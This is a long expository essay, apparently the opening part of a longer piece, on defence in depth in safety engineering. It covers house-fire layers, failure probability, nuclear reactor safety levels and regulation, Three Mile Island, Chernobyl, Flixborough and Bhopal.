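# Defence in depth in nuclear power, chemical processing and aviation, and its lessons for AI safety

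## What defence in depth is and how layers are supposed to protect

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several successive protections between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that the failure of one protection does not by itself cause the harm. Engineers developed the idea in nuclear power, chemical processing and aviation, where a single accident can kill hundreds of people or force a region to evacuate, and AI companies have since borrowed the term for their own safety measures. Engineers use several protections because designers make mistakes, equipment breaks, operators misjudge, and nobody can list in advance all the ways in which this will happen. Even an excellent protection may have a flaw that everyone has missed.

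Wellock (2016), a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would face another line behind it. During the Second World War, the people responsible for safety at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". In 1965, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

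### A house at night

A house fire can illustrate the basic vocabulary of defence in depth. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) describes one in Michigan that started when a space heater ignited clothes left to dry overnight in the sunroom of a one-storey house. The fire engulfed the sunroom and reached the dining area. The only smoke alarm, in the hallway, had no battery. Two residents died and three were injured.

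A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case the heater with cloth beside it and then the fire itself. A layer is any protection against the hazard, whether equipment, procedure or organisation. This household might have had a rule against drying clothes near the heater, a working alarm, a closed door between the sunroom and the bedrooms, sprinklers, a rehearsed way out and a fire brigade close by. Unlike most of the others, the door is a barrier, meaning a layer that physically holds the hazard back, as the metal cladding around nuclear fuel and the containment building around a reactor hold back radioactive material.

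The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) that a series of barriers gives too little assurance on its own, because the barriers themselves need protecting. For example, a bedroom door keeps smoke out only if somebody shuts it, so the habit of shutting it is also a layer.

The rule about drying clothes is prevention, which stops an accident from happening. Sprinklers and the way out are mitigation, which limits the harm once an accident has begun. The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant behaves predictably in its normal state but not once it is damaged, so measures that keep it in its normal state generally work better than measures that cope with damage. But prevention alone is not enough. A US task force on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania held that every level of prevention has a limit, because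 systems and operators interact in ways nobody anticipated and because shared faults can escape detection (quoted in Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*).

Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or mitigation depends on which event one calls the accident. A smoke alarm normally counts as mitigation, but it can also be preventive. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens cites, more than a fifth of the people whose alarm had gone off said that, the last time it did, it had warned them of something that could have become a fire.

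House fires give a rough measure of how much protection each added layer provides. Ahrens used American fire-department reports from 2012 to 2016 to compare deaths per thousand reported fires. Compared with homes that had neither alarms nor sprinklers, the death rate was 23 per cent lower in homes with battery-powered alarms, 63 per cent lower with alarms wired to the mains, and 90 per cent lower with both wired alarms and sprinklers. The rate with both was nearly three-quarters lower than with wired alarms alone, but this probably overstates the effect of the sprinklers. Building codes have required wired alarms in new homes for many years, so the better-protected homes are also likely to be newer. Monitored alarm systems also bring out the fire brigade for small fires that would otherwise go unreported, which lowers the number of deaths per reported fire without saving anyone.

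### How layers fail

Redundancy means having more than one item able to do the same job, such as a second smoke alarm in the hallway, in case one breaks. Diversity means doing the same job by different means, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat them all. *Home Smoke Alarms* (Washington State Fire Marshal's Office, 2024) notes that ionisation sensors respond better to flaming fires and photoelectric sensors to smouldering ones. A hallway with one alarm of each type has both redundancy and diversity. Some alarms contain both sensors, but if the sensors share a battery, a dead battery disables both.

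The missing battery in Michigan was a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until the layer has to work. Until there is a fire, an alarm without a battery is as silent as a working one. Ahrens found that alarms operated in 88 per cent of the fires large enough to trigger them. When they failed to operate, the cause was a missing or disconnected battery in 43 per cent of cases, a dead battery in 25 per cent and a defective unit in only 5 per cent. This layer also weakens over time. When firefighters in Dallas revisited homes that had received alarms with long-life lithium batteries, they found 84 per cent of the alarms working in the second year and 22 per cent in the tenth.

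Householders are poor judges of whether their alarms work. For its *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission surveyed 1,060 households and tested the alarms in 985 of them. About 99 per cent of households had a smoke alarm, but an estimated 16 per cent had no working alarm of any kind, and a third of those with smoke alarms never tested them. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, roughly one in six had at least one faulty alarm.

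A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more layers fail. A second alarm adds little protection if the family never changes the batteries, and a power cut stops every wired alarm that has no battery backup. The problem is worse when the shared cause also starts the accident. An electrical fault can ignite a wall and cut the current to the alarm on it. A drunk person who falls asleep with a lit cigarette can start a fire, and Ahrens reports that people under the influence of alcohol are less likely to wake when an alarm sounds.

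The IAEA singles out fire, flooding and earthquakes because each can cause a reactor accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Physical separation protects duplicate equipment from a single fire or flood, while diversity protects it from a single error in design, manufacture or maintenance. Two identical alarms at opposite ends of a house are separated but not diverse, so a manufacturing flaw in that model would silence both.

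Layers can also interfere with one another when each works as intended. Moinuddin, Bruck and Long, whose experiments Ahrens summarises, found that a closed door blocked smoke so well that alarms in hallways and adjacent rooms detected none. A CPSC study found that even a lightweight door reduces the sound of an alarm in another room by 10 to 20 decibels. Moinuddin and colleagues recommended interconnected alarms in every room, which let the household keep both layers but make the system more elaborate.

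### The arithmetic

In engineering, a demand is an occasion when a layer has to act. Suppose a house has three layers of protection against death by fire (an alarm, a closed door and sprinklers), any one of which is enough to save the occupants, and each fails on one demand in ten. This is close to the 12 per cent failure rate for alarms in Ahrens's data, but it is only illustrative for the door and sprinklers.

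Now take a thousand fires. If the layers fail independently, the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. The alarm fails in 100 of the fires. In 10 of those 100 the door fails as well, and in one of those 10 the sprinklers fail too:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the three layers fail independently, one fire in a thousand gets past all of them. Suppose instead that they always fail together. The 100 fires in that thousand that get past the alarm then also get past the door and the sprinklers, so the chance of total failure is 0.1 and the second and third layers add no protection.

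Both results come from one general rule:

P(all three fail) = P(alarm fails) × P(door fails, given that the alarm has failed) × P(sprinklers fail, given that both have failed)

If the layers fail independently, the last two terms are the ordinary failure rates, 0.1 each, while if all the layers always fail together, both terms are 1. Real systems lie between these extremes, and much of safety engineering consists of arguing about where. The popular Swiss cheese model, in which an accident passes through the slices when their holes line up, also doesn't specify how often the holes line up for a common reason.

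Testing each layer separately does not show whether the layers fail independently. An inspector who checks alarms, doors and sprinklers one at a time will record a failure rate of one in ten for each, whether the failures are independent or share a cause. Yet a hundred times as many fires get past all three layers in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires data on how often the layers fail together, but such failures are rare and waiting for them is dangerous.

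Multiplying the layers' failure rates is still attractive because it makes a plant's safety easier to demonstrate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a single protection fails less than once in a thousand demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Three independent layers could reach the same figure if each failed less than once in ten demands, which takes only about 30 trials per layer to show. The IAEA makes the same argument without these numbers. If a plant has several independent levels of protection, each needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can estimate moderate failure rates from past experience. If the levels are fewer or depend on one another, each must be much more reliable, and the data to prove it are hard to obtain. But testing each layer separately does not show that the layers are independent, so the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on other evidence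 that they are.

### What counts as a layer

To multiply the failure probabilities of layers, one must first count the layers, and it is not always clear what counts as one. Two alarms in one hallway could be two layers, or one layer with some redundancy. Drouin and colleagues, who reviewed some sixty years of documents for the NRC, raise the same question about duplicate equipment in reactors, and official usage does not answer it. They report that the term defence in depth "has not always been used or defined consistently". Many documents discuss it at length, but the reviewers found only six that define it.

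Some of the disagreement is about wording. All six definitions include both prevention and mitigation, and almost all describe successive measures. The wider literature also largely agrees that the purpose is to compensate for uncertainty, including uncertainty about events that nobody has thought of. There is less agreement on what the layers are. In early documents they tended to be physical barriers, and in later ones they were functions, such as halting an accident before it grows. The number of layers ranges from two to five. The IAEA's scheme has five, from preventing faults to emergency response outside the plant. Drouin and colleagues did not find this variation surprising, since authors had used the concept in whatever way suited the document they were writing.

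More awkwardly, most of this literature gives no criterion for deciding whether a plant has enough defence in depth. A designer could satisfy all six definitions and still not know whether to add another layer.

Industries and their critics differ on what makes layers protective. Nuclear regulators prescribe the layers in advance and want each one in place even where calculation suggests the plant could manage without it. Chemical engineers prefer to remove or reduce the hazard first, then count as protection only the layers that pass a test of independence. Aircraft designers arrange systems so that no single failure brings down the aeroplane, and correct their designs according to what goes wrong in service. Critics in several fields distrust added layers altogether, because each one brings new ways to fail and can hide failures in the others.

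## Nuclear power: fixed levels of defence for what calculation may miss

American officials began to demand several protections for each nuclear reactor in the 1950s, when they had too little operating experience to estimate how often a large reactor would have a serious accident. In March 1956 Willard Libby, acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set out the approach in a letter to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper. Drouin and colleagues think the letter is probably the earliest account of defence in depth for reactors, although Libby did not use the term. He wanted applicants to identify every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, and to make such accidents acceptably unlikely through design and careful operation. He also required the reactor building and the isolation of the site to serve as "a vital second line of defense" that would protect the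 public if an accident happened anyway.

The following year the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the possible consequences of major accidents at large reactors. The AEC reasoned that destruction of the core would cost the owners a lot of money, but would endanger the public only if the reactor vessel and the building around it also failed. The AEC conceded that these buildings were not impregnable. Engineers designed them to confine accidents that "can be regarded as credible", so the public's protection depended on a judgement of which accidents were credible.

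In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, Wellock traced the phrase to a 1958 description of safety in plutonium extraction at Hanford. The early Hanford reactors already had a backup to the backup shutdown system, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. After the war, AEC committees sorted protections into inherently safe features, physical barriers and active systems, but experts disagreed about how much weight to give each. In the 1965 letter to Congress, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg used the phrase to mean both safeguards against a serious accident and containment of any release.

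By 1967 the AEC had a fixed list of three lines of defence, which Clifford Beck, its deputy director of regulation, described to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The first was high quality in design, construction and operation, to make accidents rare. The second was safety systems, such as duplicate shutdown devices and emergency power supplies, to stop a malfunction from becoming a major accident. The third was systems to limit any radioactive release, including the containment building and the water sprays inside it. At hearings in 1971, AEC staff explained that the later lines were needed because, however excellent the design and the quality checks, "they must be acknowledged to be imperfect".

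The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, described a longer scheme of four barriers and five levels in its 1988 report INSAG-3. INSAG-10, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, explained the scheme in more detail in 1996.

### Four barriers and five levels in a pipe break

In most power reactors, pumps push water past the fuel to carry away its heat. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water escapes, much of it as steam. The chain reaction soon stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power. Fuel left without water will eventually melt.

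Four barriers stand between the radioactive material and the public. The innermost is the fuel, ceramic pellets of uranium oxide that trap most fission products as long as the pellets do not overheat. The pellets are sealed in a metal tube called the cladding. If the cladding gets too hot, it can burst, and its zirconium reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode. The third barrier is the coolant boundary, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the water. The pipe break has already opened this barrier, and it strains the other three. The outermost barrier is the containment, a building that must withstand the pressure of the escaping steam and leak very little.

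The five levels of defence are measures that keep these barriers intact or protect people if the barriers fail. Level 1 is meant to stop the pipe from breaking. Designers choose proven materials and leave a wide margin between the stress they expect and the stress the pipe can bear. Operators follow tested procedures and replace parts before they wear out.

Level 2 deals with small departures from normal operation. Inspectors look for cracks and thinning metal, instruments detect leaks, and automatic controls correct the pressure or temperature before either becomes dangerous. If a weakened pipe leaks first, operators can shut down the reactor before the pipe breaks.

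Once the pipe has broken, Level 3 takes over. Designers assume that certain accidents will happen, and a broken coolant pipe is one of these "design-basis accidents". The protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency pumps that push water into the core. The IAEA wants this equipment to be duplicated, physically separated, diverse and able to work in the conditions the accident creates. It also wants the first steps automated, so that nobody has to make the right decision in the first few minutes.

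Level 4 is for accidents worse than the designers assumed, such as a broken pipe followed by the failure of every emergency pump. The plant's staff may have time to repair a pump or bring in water by other means, because the fuel and structures take time to heat up. If they cannot save the core, they try to save the containment, for example by cooling it or by releasing steam through filters. Designers use cautious assumptions for the first three levels but rely more on best estimates of what would happen at this one. The IAEA does not allow designers to use accident management to excuse weak design at the earlier levels.

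Level 5 is the emergency response outside the plant site. If the containment leaks badly, the authorities measure radiation, tell people to shelter or leave, and control the sale of contaminated food. The IAEA considers it inconsistent with defence in depth to drop the emergency plans on the grounds that the other levels should make them unnecessary.

### Why a plant may not run without one of its layers

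INSAG-10 states that having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to operate a plant without one of them, and that all of them should normally be available when the reactor is producing power.

An example with invented numbers shows the rule's drawback. Suppose a plant has four independent layers and each fails on one demand in ten, so that all four fail on one demand in 10,000. If one layer is out of service for a week, the chance that the remaining three all fail on a given demand that week is one in 1,000. Averaged over the year, the chance of total failure per demand rises by only about 17 per cent. A manager could reasonably argue that so small an increase does not justify shutting down the plant.

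The 17 per cent figure holds only if the layers are independent. If the three remaining layers share a flaw, the missing one may have been the only layer unaffected by it, and nobody will know this in advance. The IAEA lists factors that analysts struggle to quantify, including common-cause failures, software reliability, some kinds of human error and the way a plant is organised. It therefore asks designers to limit the influence of these factors through fixed rules, without waiting for an estimate. The manager's argument also applies equally to any of the four layers, so a plant that accepted it once would have no obvious reason to refuse it the next time.

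American reviewers had been slightly more flexible in 1976, after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Drouin and colleagues quote their view that greater strength in one line of defence could compensate "in some measure" for deficiencies in the others. This is compatible with INSAG-10 as long as the deficient line still exists.

The fixed scheme cannot work if the steel vessel around the core suddenly bursts, because no independent level could be relied on to cope. For such events, the IAEA accepts several precautions instead of several levels, including better materials, regular inspection and extra margins of strength. These all make the same failure less likely, but none of them helps much once it has happened.

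### What the Reactor Safety Study calculated

In the early 1970s the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from American reactors. His team published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. They analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent the rest.

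Rasmussen's team began with an event that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and drew an "event tree" that branched wherever a safety system could work or fail. To find how often a system would fail, they drew a "fault tree", tracing the failure back to the broken pumps, stuck valves, power cuts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. A core would melt this way once in a million years of operation. If the containment fails in one of every ten such accidents, a large release would occur once in ten million years. The team added up many such sequences, then used weather and population data to estimate how many people each release would harm.

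The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and that most meltdowns would cause few or no immediate deaths. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances, made worse by further equipment failures and human mistakes, contributed more to the risk.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation from the AEC, that the study's methods were valuable but that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

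### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant. The reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it, then stuck open.

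A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. The valve was still open, and reactor coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace the water, but the operators, misled by an instrument reading, believed the system held too much and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and only a small amount of radioactive material reached the surrounding area.

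At Three Mile Island, several levels failed in ways that the scheme had not accounted for. INSAG-10 gives power-operated relief valves as an example of Level 2 equipment, which is meant to correct a disturbance before it becomes an accident, but one of these valves caused the loss of coolant. The Level 3 emergency cooling worked until operators turned it down. The closed valves on the backup feedwater line were a latent failure.

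An NRC task force, whose reports Drouin and colleagues summarise, found that many of these events had been known to be possible. Regulators had left operator error, extensive core damage and large quantities of hydrogen out of the design basis because plants had safety features to prevent them. They had trusted the earlier layers and so had not prepared for them to fail. The task force still thought defence in depth was sound and blamed the way the industry and its regulator had applied it.

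The main additions concerned what to do after several things had gone wrong. Analysts had found that most severe accidents leave a substantial time between the first failure and the point when the core can no longer be saved. According to the IAEA, plants now prepared for the complete loss of a duplicated system, such as all electrical power, and trained staff to manage accidents that the designers had not assumed. They also adopted "symptom-oriented" procedures, which tell operators how to respond to what the instruments show, such as falling pressure, even if they don't know the cause. Emergency planning inside and outside the plant received more attention, as did learning from incidents elsewhere. American operators founded their own institute for such learning.

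The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began on 26 April 1986 during a safety test of whether Unit 4's turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The operators had switched off the emergency core cooling and bypassed some automatic shutdown signals. They were also running the reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable because more steam in the core increased the power. When they tried to shut it down, the control rods at first increased the reaction in part of the core because of the graphite sections at their ends. Power surged and explosions tore the reactor open. The plant had no containment building able to hold such a release, and the core went on emitting radioactive material for about ten days. The authorities did not begin evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat until the following afternoon.

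At Three Mile Island, the last barrier had made up for failures elsewhere. At Chernobyl, the design was unstable, the operators had disabled protections that might have stopped the surge, and there was no strong outer barrier. The IAEA concluded that a plant's organisation matters as much as its equipment, and that a country needs an effective regulator and a "safety culture", meaning a shared commitment to put safety first. INSAG-10 treats safety culture, quality assurance and cautious assumptions as prerequisites for all five levels. This is sensible, but because the levels share these prerequisites, an organisation that neglects safety can weaken all five.

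### Structuralists and rationalists

According to Drouin and colleagues, American regulators understood defence in depth for roughly the first thirty years only as a set of required barriers and lines of defence. As risk calculation improved in the 1990s, some regulators asked whether a plant needed all of these layers. J. N. Sorenson and colleagues named the two sides of the dispute in a 1999 conference paper, and the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards used the names in a letter that May.

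Structuralists see defence in depth in the structure of the regulations and of the plants that comply with them. For each protection in a design, they ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and require a further safeguard in case it does. They will not accept prevention alone, so they want a containment and an emergency plan at every plant, however unlikely a meltdown is calculated to be.

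Rationalists use layers to compensate for uncertainties and omissions in the risk calculation. They would first set a limit, such as a maximum frequency of core damage, then calculate whether the plant meets it, and then add protection where the uncertainty in the result is too great. If the calculation is reliable and the risk is well below the limit, a rationalist may see no need for a layer that a structuralist would insist on.

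The Three Mile Island accident provides evidence for both risk calculation and fixed levels of defence. Rasmussen's team had pointed to small leaks and human error when the rules concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the IAEA judged that the accident confirmed many results of the early risk studies. But the reactor had the containment that limited the harm because officials had required one since the 1950s, before anyone could calculate how often it would be needed.

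Rationalists mainly object that the structuralist method has no stopping point, because one can ask "what if this fails?" of every new layer. Thomas Kress, a member of the advisory committee, objected in 2000 that there was no criterion for limiting defence in depth. The committee wanted regulators to show, as quantitatively as possible, that each measure was both necessary and sufficient. It also acknowledged that how much uncertainty to accept would have to be a policy decision.

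Structuralists can reply that the most dangerous uncertainty is about what the analysts left out, which their calculations cannot measure. Kress proposed having experts estimate this uncertainty. But experts who estimate the gaps in a model will often share the assumptions of the people who built it, and before 1979 experts had decided that a badly damaged core did not belong in the design basis. The rationalist method gives a clear answer where the model is good, but it is weakest for new designs, whose failures nobody has seen yet.

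Sorenson and colleagues proposed a compromise. Regulators would keep the structuralist approach for broad requirements, such as having both prevention and mitigation, and use the rationalist approach to decide how much equipment each needs. The group thought this was the practical course for now, but expected the rationalist view to provide the stronger theoretical foundation eventually.

### The seven tests of Regulatory Guide 1.174

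The NRC had already begun to combine the two approaches in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which it first issued in 1998. The guide is for plant owners who want to change the conditions under which the NRC licensed their plant, for instance by testing a pump less often. The owner calculates how much the change would add to the risk. An increase in the frequency of core damage of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. But a small number is not enough, because the owner must also show that the change preserves defence in depth. In the 2011 revision, which Drouin and colleagues reproduce, this means passing seven tests:

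- The plant keeps a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences.
- The owner does not rely too heavily on programmes, such as extra inspections or procedures, to compensate for the change.
- Systems keep as much redundancy, independence and diversity as the expected frequency of demands, their consequences and the uncertainties call for.
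- Defences against common-cause failures remain, and the owner has looked for new ones that the change might introduce.
- The barriers remain as independent of one another as before.
- Defences against human error remain.
- The plant still meets the intent of its original design criteria.

Suppose an owner wants to replace an automatic valve with a manual one that an operator would open in an emergency. The owner calculates that the added risk is tiny because the operator will almost always open it in time. A reviewer could still object that the plant would depend too much on a procedure and lose a defence against human error. If the operator is also responsible for a second safety system, one confused person could defeat both.

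The tests on balance, barriers and original design criteria are structuralist, since they protect features of the plant regardless of the calculated risk. The redundancy test is closer to the rationalist view, because it bases the amount of duplication on frequency, consequences and uncertainty. An owner has to pass both kinds of test, so neither a favourable risk calculation nor a full set of layers is enough.

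The compromise leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. The guide does not quantify a "reasonable" balance or "over-reliance", so two competent reviewers could disagree about the manual valve. The tests also apply to changes at plants that the NRC has already licensed under detailed rules, so they protect an existing set of layers but are less useful for designing a new one.

### What the 2026 rule leaves to the applicant

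Those detailed rules assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water. Developers of other types, such as reactors cooled by gas or molten salt, had to request exemptions from requirements that did not fit their designs. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules for any reactor technology. The resulting rules, Part 53 of the federal energy regulations, offer an optional route to a licence. The NRC published them on 30 March 2026, and they took effect on 29 April.

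The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) defines defence in depth as "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense" in the design and operating procedures, so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust. This definition is fairly structuralist, but it gives the layers the purpose that rationalists give them, which is to compensate for uncertainties.

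Section 53.250, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth* (2026), requires every plant to have measures that compensate for uncertainty in the safety analysis. The uncertainties include gaps in knowledge and in computer models, the performance of barriers, the reliability of equipment and staff, and the effectiveness of programmes such as maintenance. Under the section's last paragraph, the safety analysis may not "exclusively rely upon a single engineered design feature ...". The ban covers events ranging from fairly common to very unlikely, but not design-basis accidents, which the NRC analyses separately to decide which equipment must meet the strictest standards.

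The NRC added the word "exclusively" late, to match its own description of the rule, as it explained in its replies to comments on the draft (NRC, 2026). It also explained that the requirement differs from the older "single-failure criterion", under which a safety system must still do its job when any one of its components fails. Part 53 allows a component to have no backup, as long as the plant has other means of dealing with the events in question.

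The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the NRC to delete the requirement as too prescriptive. Other commenters wanted to drop the ban on relying on a single measure, arguing that an applicant who had dealt with the uncertainty should not need a second measure. This is almost exactly the rationalist position, and the NRC rejected it. The agency replied that Part 53 gives applicants so much freedom elsewhere that, without an explicit requirement, a design might include only prevention or only mitigation. The NRC also refused another commenter's request to extend the ban to design-basis accidents.

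Part 53 still leaves most decisions to the applicant. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it omits the general design criteria, the list of features that the older rules require of water-cooled reactors. Applicants instead assess how their design could fail and propose criteria to suit it. They need not build a conventional containment if they can show that a "functional containment", a combination of barriers such as specially coated fuel, will hold back the radioactive material.

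Applicants may also take credit for inherent characteristics, such as a core that produces less power as it heats up. One commenter wanted the NRC to allow sole reliance on such a characteristic only if tests showed it to be at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC agreed that credit should have limits, but it did not set that reliability standard. Applicants can support their case with analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these. The ban on sole reliance lists engineered features, human actions and programmes, but not inherent characteristics.

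Part 53 thus requires at least two layers and leaves the applicant to propose them, show that they are independent and argue that they are enough. The NRC judges each case and admits that its guidance cannot be very prescriptive because designs vary so much. Another NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give applicants for conventional reactors some of this freedom by letting them depart from the general design criteria without an exemption. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, wrote that the proposal may be the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation.

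## Chemical processing: remove the hazard, then count the layers that remain

A nuclear reactor cannot run without radioactive fuel, so nuclear regulators take the hazard as given and concentrate on the protections around it. Chemical companies can often reduce the hazard itself by making the same product from safer materials or keeping less of a dangerous material on site. Since the 1970s, many chemical engineers have argued that designers should do this first and add protective layers only against the hazards that remain.

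### Flixborough

The argument grew out of an explosion at Flixborough, in the east of England, on 1 June 1974. The Nypro works there made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, six reactors in a row oxidised cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, by passing air through it at 155°C. Only high pressure kept the cyclohexane liquid at that temperature, so any that escaped would immediately turn into vapour and spray.

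In March the fifth reactor developed a crack about six feet long. Managers removed it and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official inquiry, found that the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated whether the pipe and the flexible joints at its ends could withstand the sideways forces on them, and nobody pressure-tested the assembly before fitting it. The works engineer had left early in the year, and no one still on site had the training and authority to object. Two months later, on a weekend when far fewer people were at work than on a weekday, the pipe gave way and the vapour exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

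The plant's protective layers included safety valves on the reactor system, set to open at 11 kilograms per square centimetre, or about 10.8 bar. But according to calculations reported in The Chemical Engineer (2024), the temporary pipe's joints were very likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, so the pipe could burst before the valves opened. A single modification had created a new way for cyclohexane to escape and made the existing protection useless against it.

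The inquiry considered whether such plants should have more layers, such as automatic cut-off valves and tanks that a leaking system could empty into. It thought these might be appropriate in some cases, but that in others "the added complexity might induce more dangers than it eliminated". It suggested that a company would often get more safety for its money by improving the original plant.

Trevor Kletz of ICI, then a large British chemical company, asked why the plant had contained so much cyclohexane. Only about 6 per cent of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, and the rest was recirculated. Kletz later wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the unreacted material got a series of "free rides", and called such processes inefficient as well as hazardous. A process that converted more of its raw material on each pass would need less of it in the plant, so a leak would release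 less. Kletz made this argument in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

### Four ways to make a hazard smaller

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard instead of guarding against it. Dennis Hendershot's 2012 article in CEP, the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists four ways to do this: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

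Minimising means using less of the dangerous material. Kletz's example is a reactor that is a long, thin tube instead of a large pot. In theory, a tube with a 5-centimetre bore can carry 20,000 tonnes of material a year. If the tube breaks, its width limits the rate of the leak, and an operator can stop the leak by closing a valve.

Substitution replaces a hazardous material with a safer one. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid, but the acid corrodes equipment, and too much of it is harmful. If they use carbon dioxide instead, a faulty controller cannot overdose the water, because the excess does not dissolve.

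A designer who has to keep a dangerous material may still be able to moderate the hazard by handling the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. AIChE gives dynamite as an early example. In 1867 Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert solid. Hendershot also counts refrigeration as moderation. This fits awkwardly with Hendershot's requirement that an inherent feature be impossible to defeat without changing the process, since someone can simply switch the refrigeration off.

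Simplification removes chances for error. Kletz describes a plant where two valves that had to be operated together were on different floors, so the job took two people, who could misunderstand each other. Moving one valve next to the other solved the problem.

Each of these differs from adding a very reliable layer, because a layer can still fail. Fire insulation on a pipe works without anyone turning it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. If the material inside the pipe does not burn, the pipe needs no insulation against fire. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) repeats Kletz's comparison with a caged tiger, in which one can keep improving the cage or exhibit a less dangerous animal that draws the same crowd.

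Kletz thought nuclear engineers had also been too quick to add equipment. At Three Mile Island, the core was only slightly lower than the steam generators, and loops in the pipes trapped steam. This kept water from circulating by convection once the pumps stopped. In later designs, a better layout allows convection to remove heat equal to 25 per cent of the reactor's full power, several times what radioactive decay produces after a shutdown. Kletz classed this as passive safety because the fuel is as hazardous as before, but it makes the plant less dependent on emergency pumps.

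Companies were slow to adopt such designs, even when they were cheaper. ICI developed a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Years later, few were in use, and most of those were not used for distillation. Distillation equipment is a small part of a project's total cost, so project managers saw little reason to risk delays with unfamiliar technology. Adding a standard safety device to a standard design was easier to justify.

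### Bhopal

In Bhopal, in central India, Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made an insecticide called Sevin from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank containing about 41 tonnes of MIC. The heat from their reaction started further reactions, which iron from corroded steel sped up. The temperature reached about 200°C. The tank's safety valve opened, and for about two hours gas poured out and drifted over the shanty towns beside the plant.

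The official death toll is 3,787, but the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) also cites figures between 5,000 and 25,000. Investigators never agreed on how the water got in. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes four theories, including a badly executed pipe-washing job and deliberate sabotage. Whichever is right, the plant's many protections should have slowed the reaction, dealt with the gas or warned people about it. The table draws on the French file and on Union Carbide's own timeline, reproduced in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985).

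| Protection | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C, so that reactions start slowly | Off since June; the MIC had been at about 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn operators of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Filling limit | Keep each tank at least half empty | Tank at least 70 per cent full |
| Spare tank | Stay empty in case another tank had a problem | Contained about a tonne of MIC |
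| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for a release of this size |
| Flare | Burn gas that got through the scrubber | Out of service for maintenance |
| Water curtain | Dilute escaping gas | Reached 10 metres; the gas came out at about 40 metres |
| Public siren | Warn the neighbours | Sounded at about 2.30 a.m., after some 40 tonnes had escaped |

These failures were linked. Turning off the refrigeration also removed a second layer, the temperature alarm, which staff disconnected because it would otherwise have rung all the time. Most of the other gaps stemmed from the plant's finances. The plant was losing about $4 million a year, and a cost-cutting programme in 1983 had reduced staff, maintenance and inspections. The scrubber, the flare and the instruments were separate equipment, but they all depended on the same maintenance budget. Neglected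 protections also contributed to the later accidents at the Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

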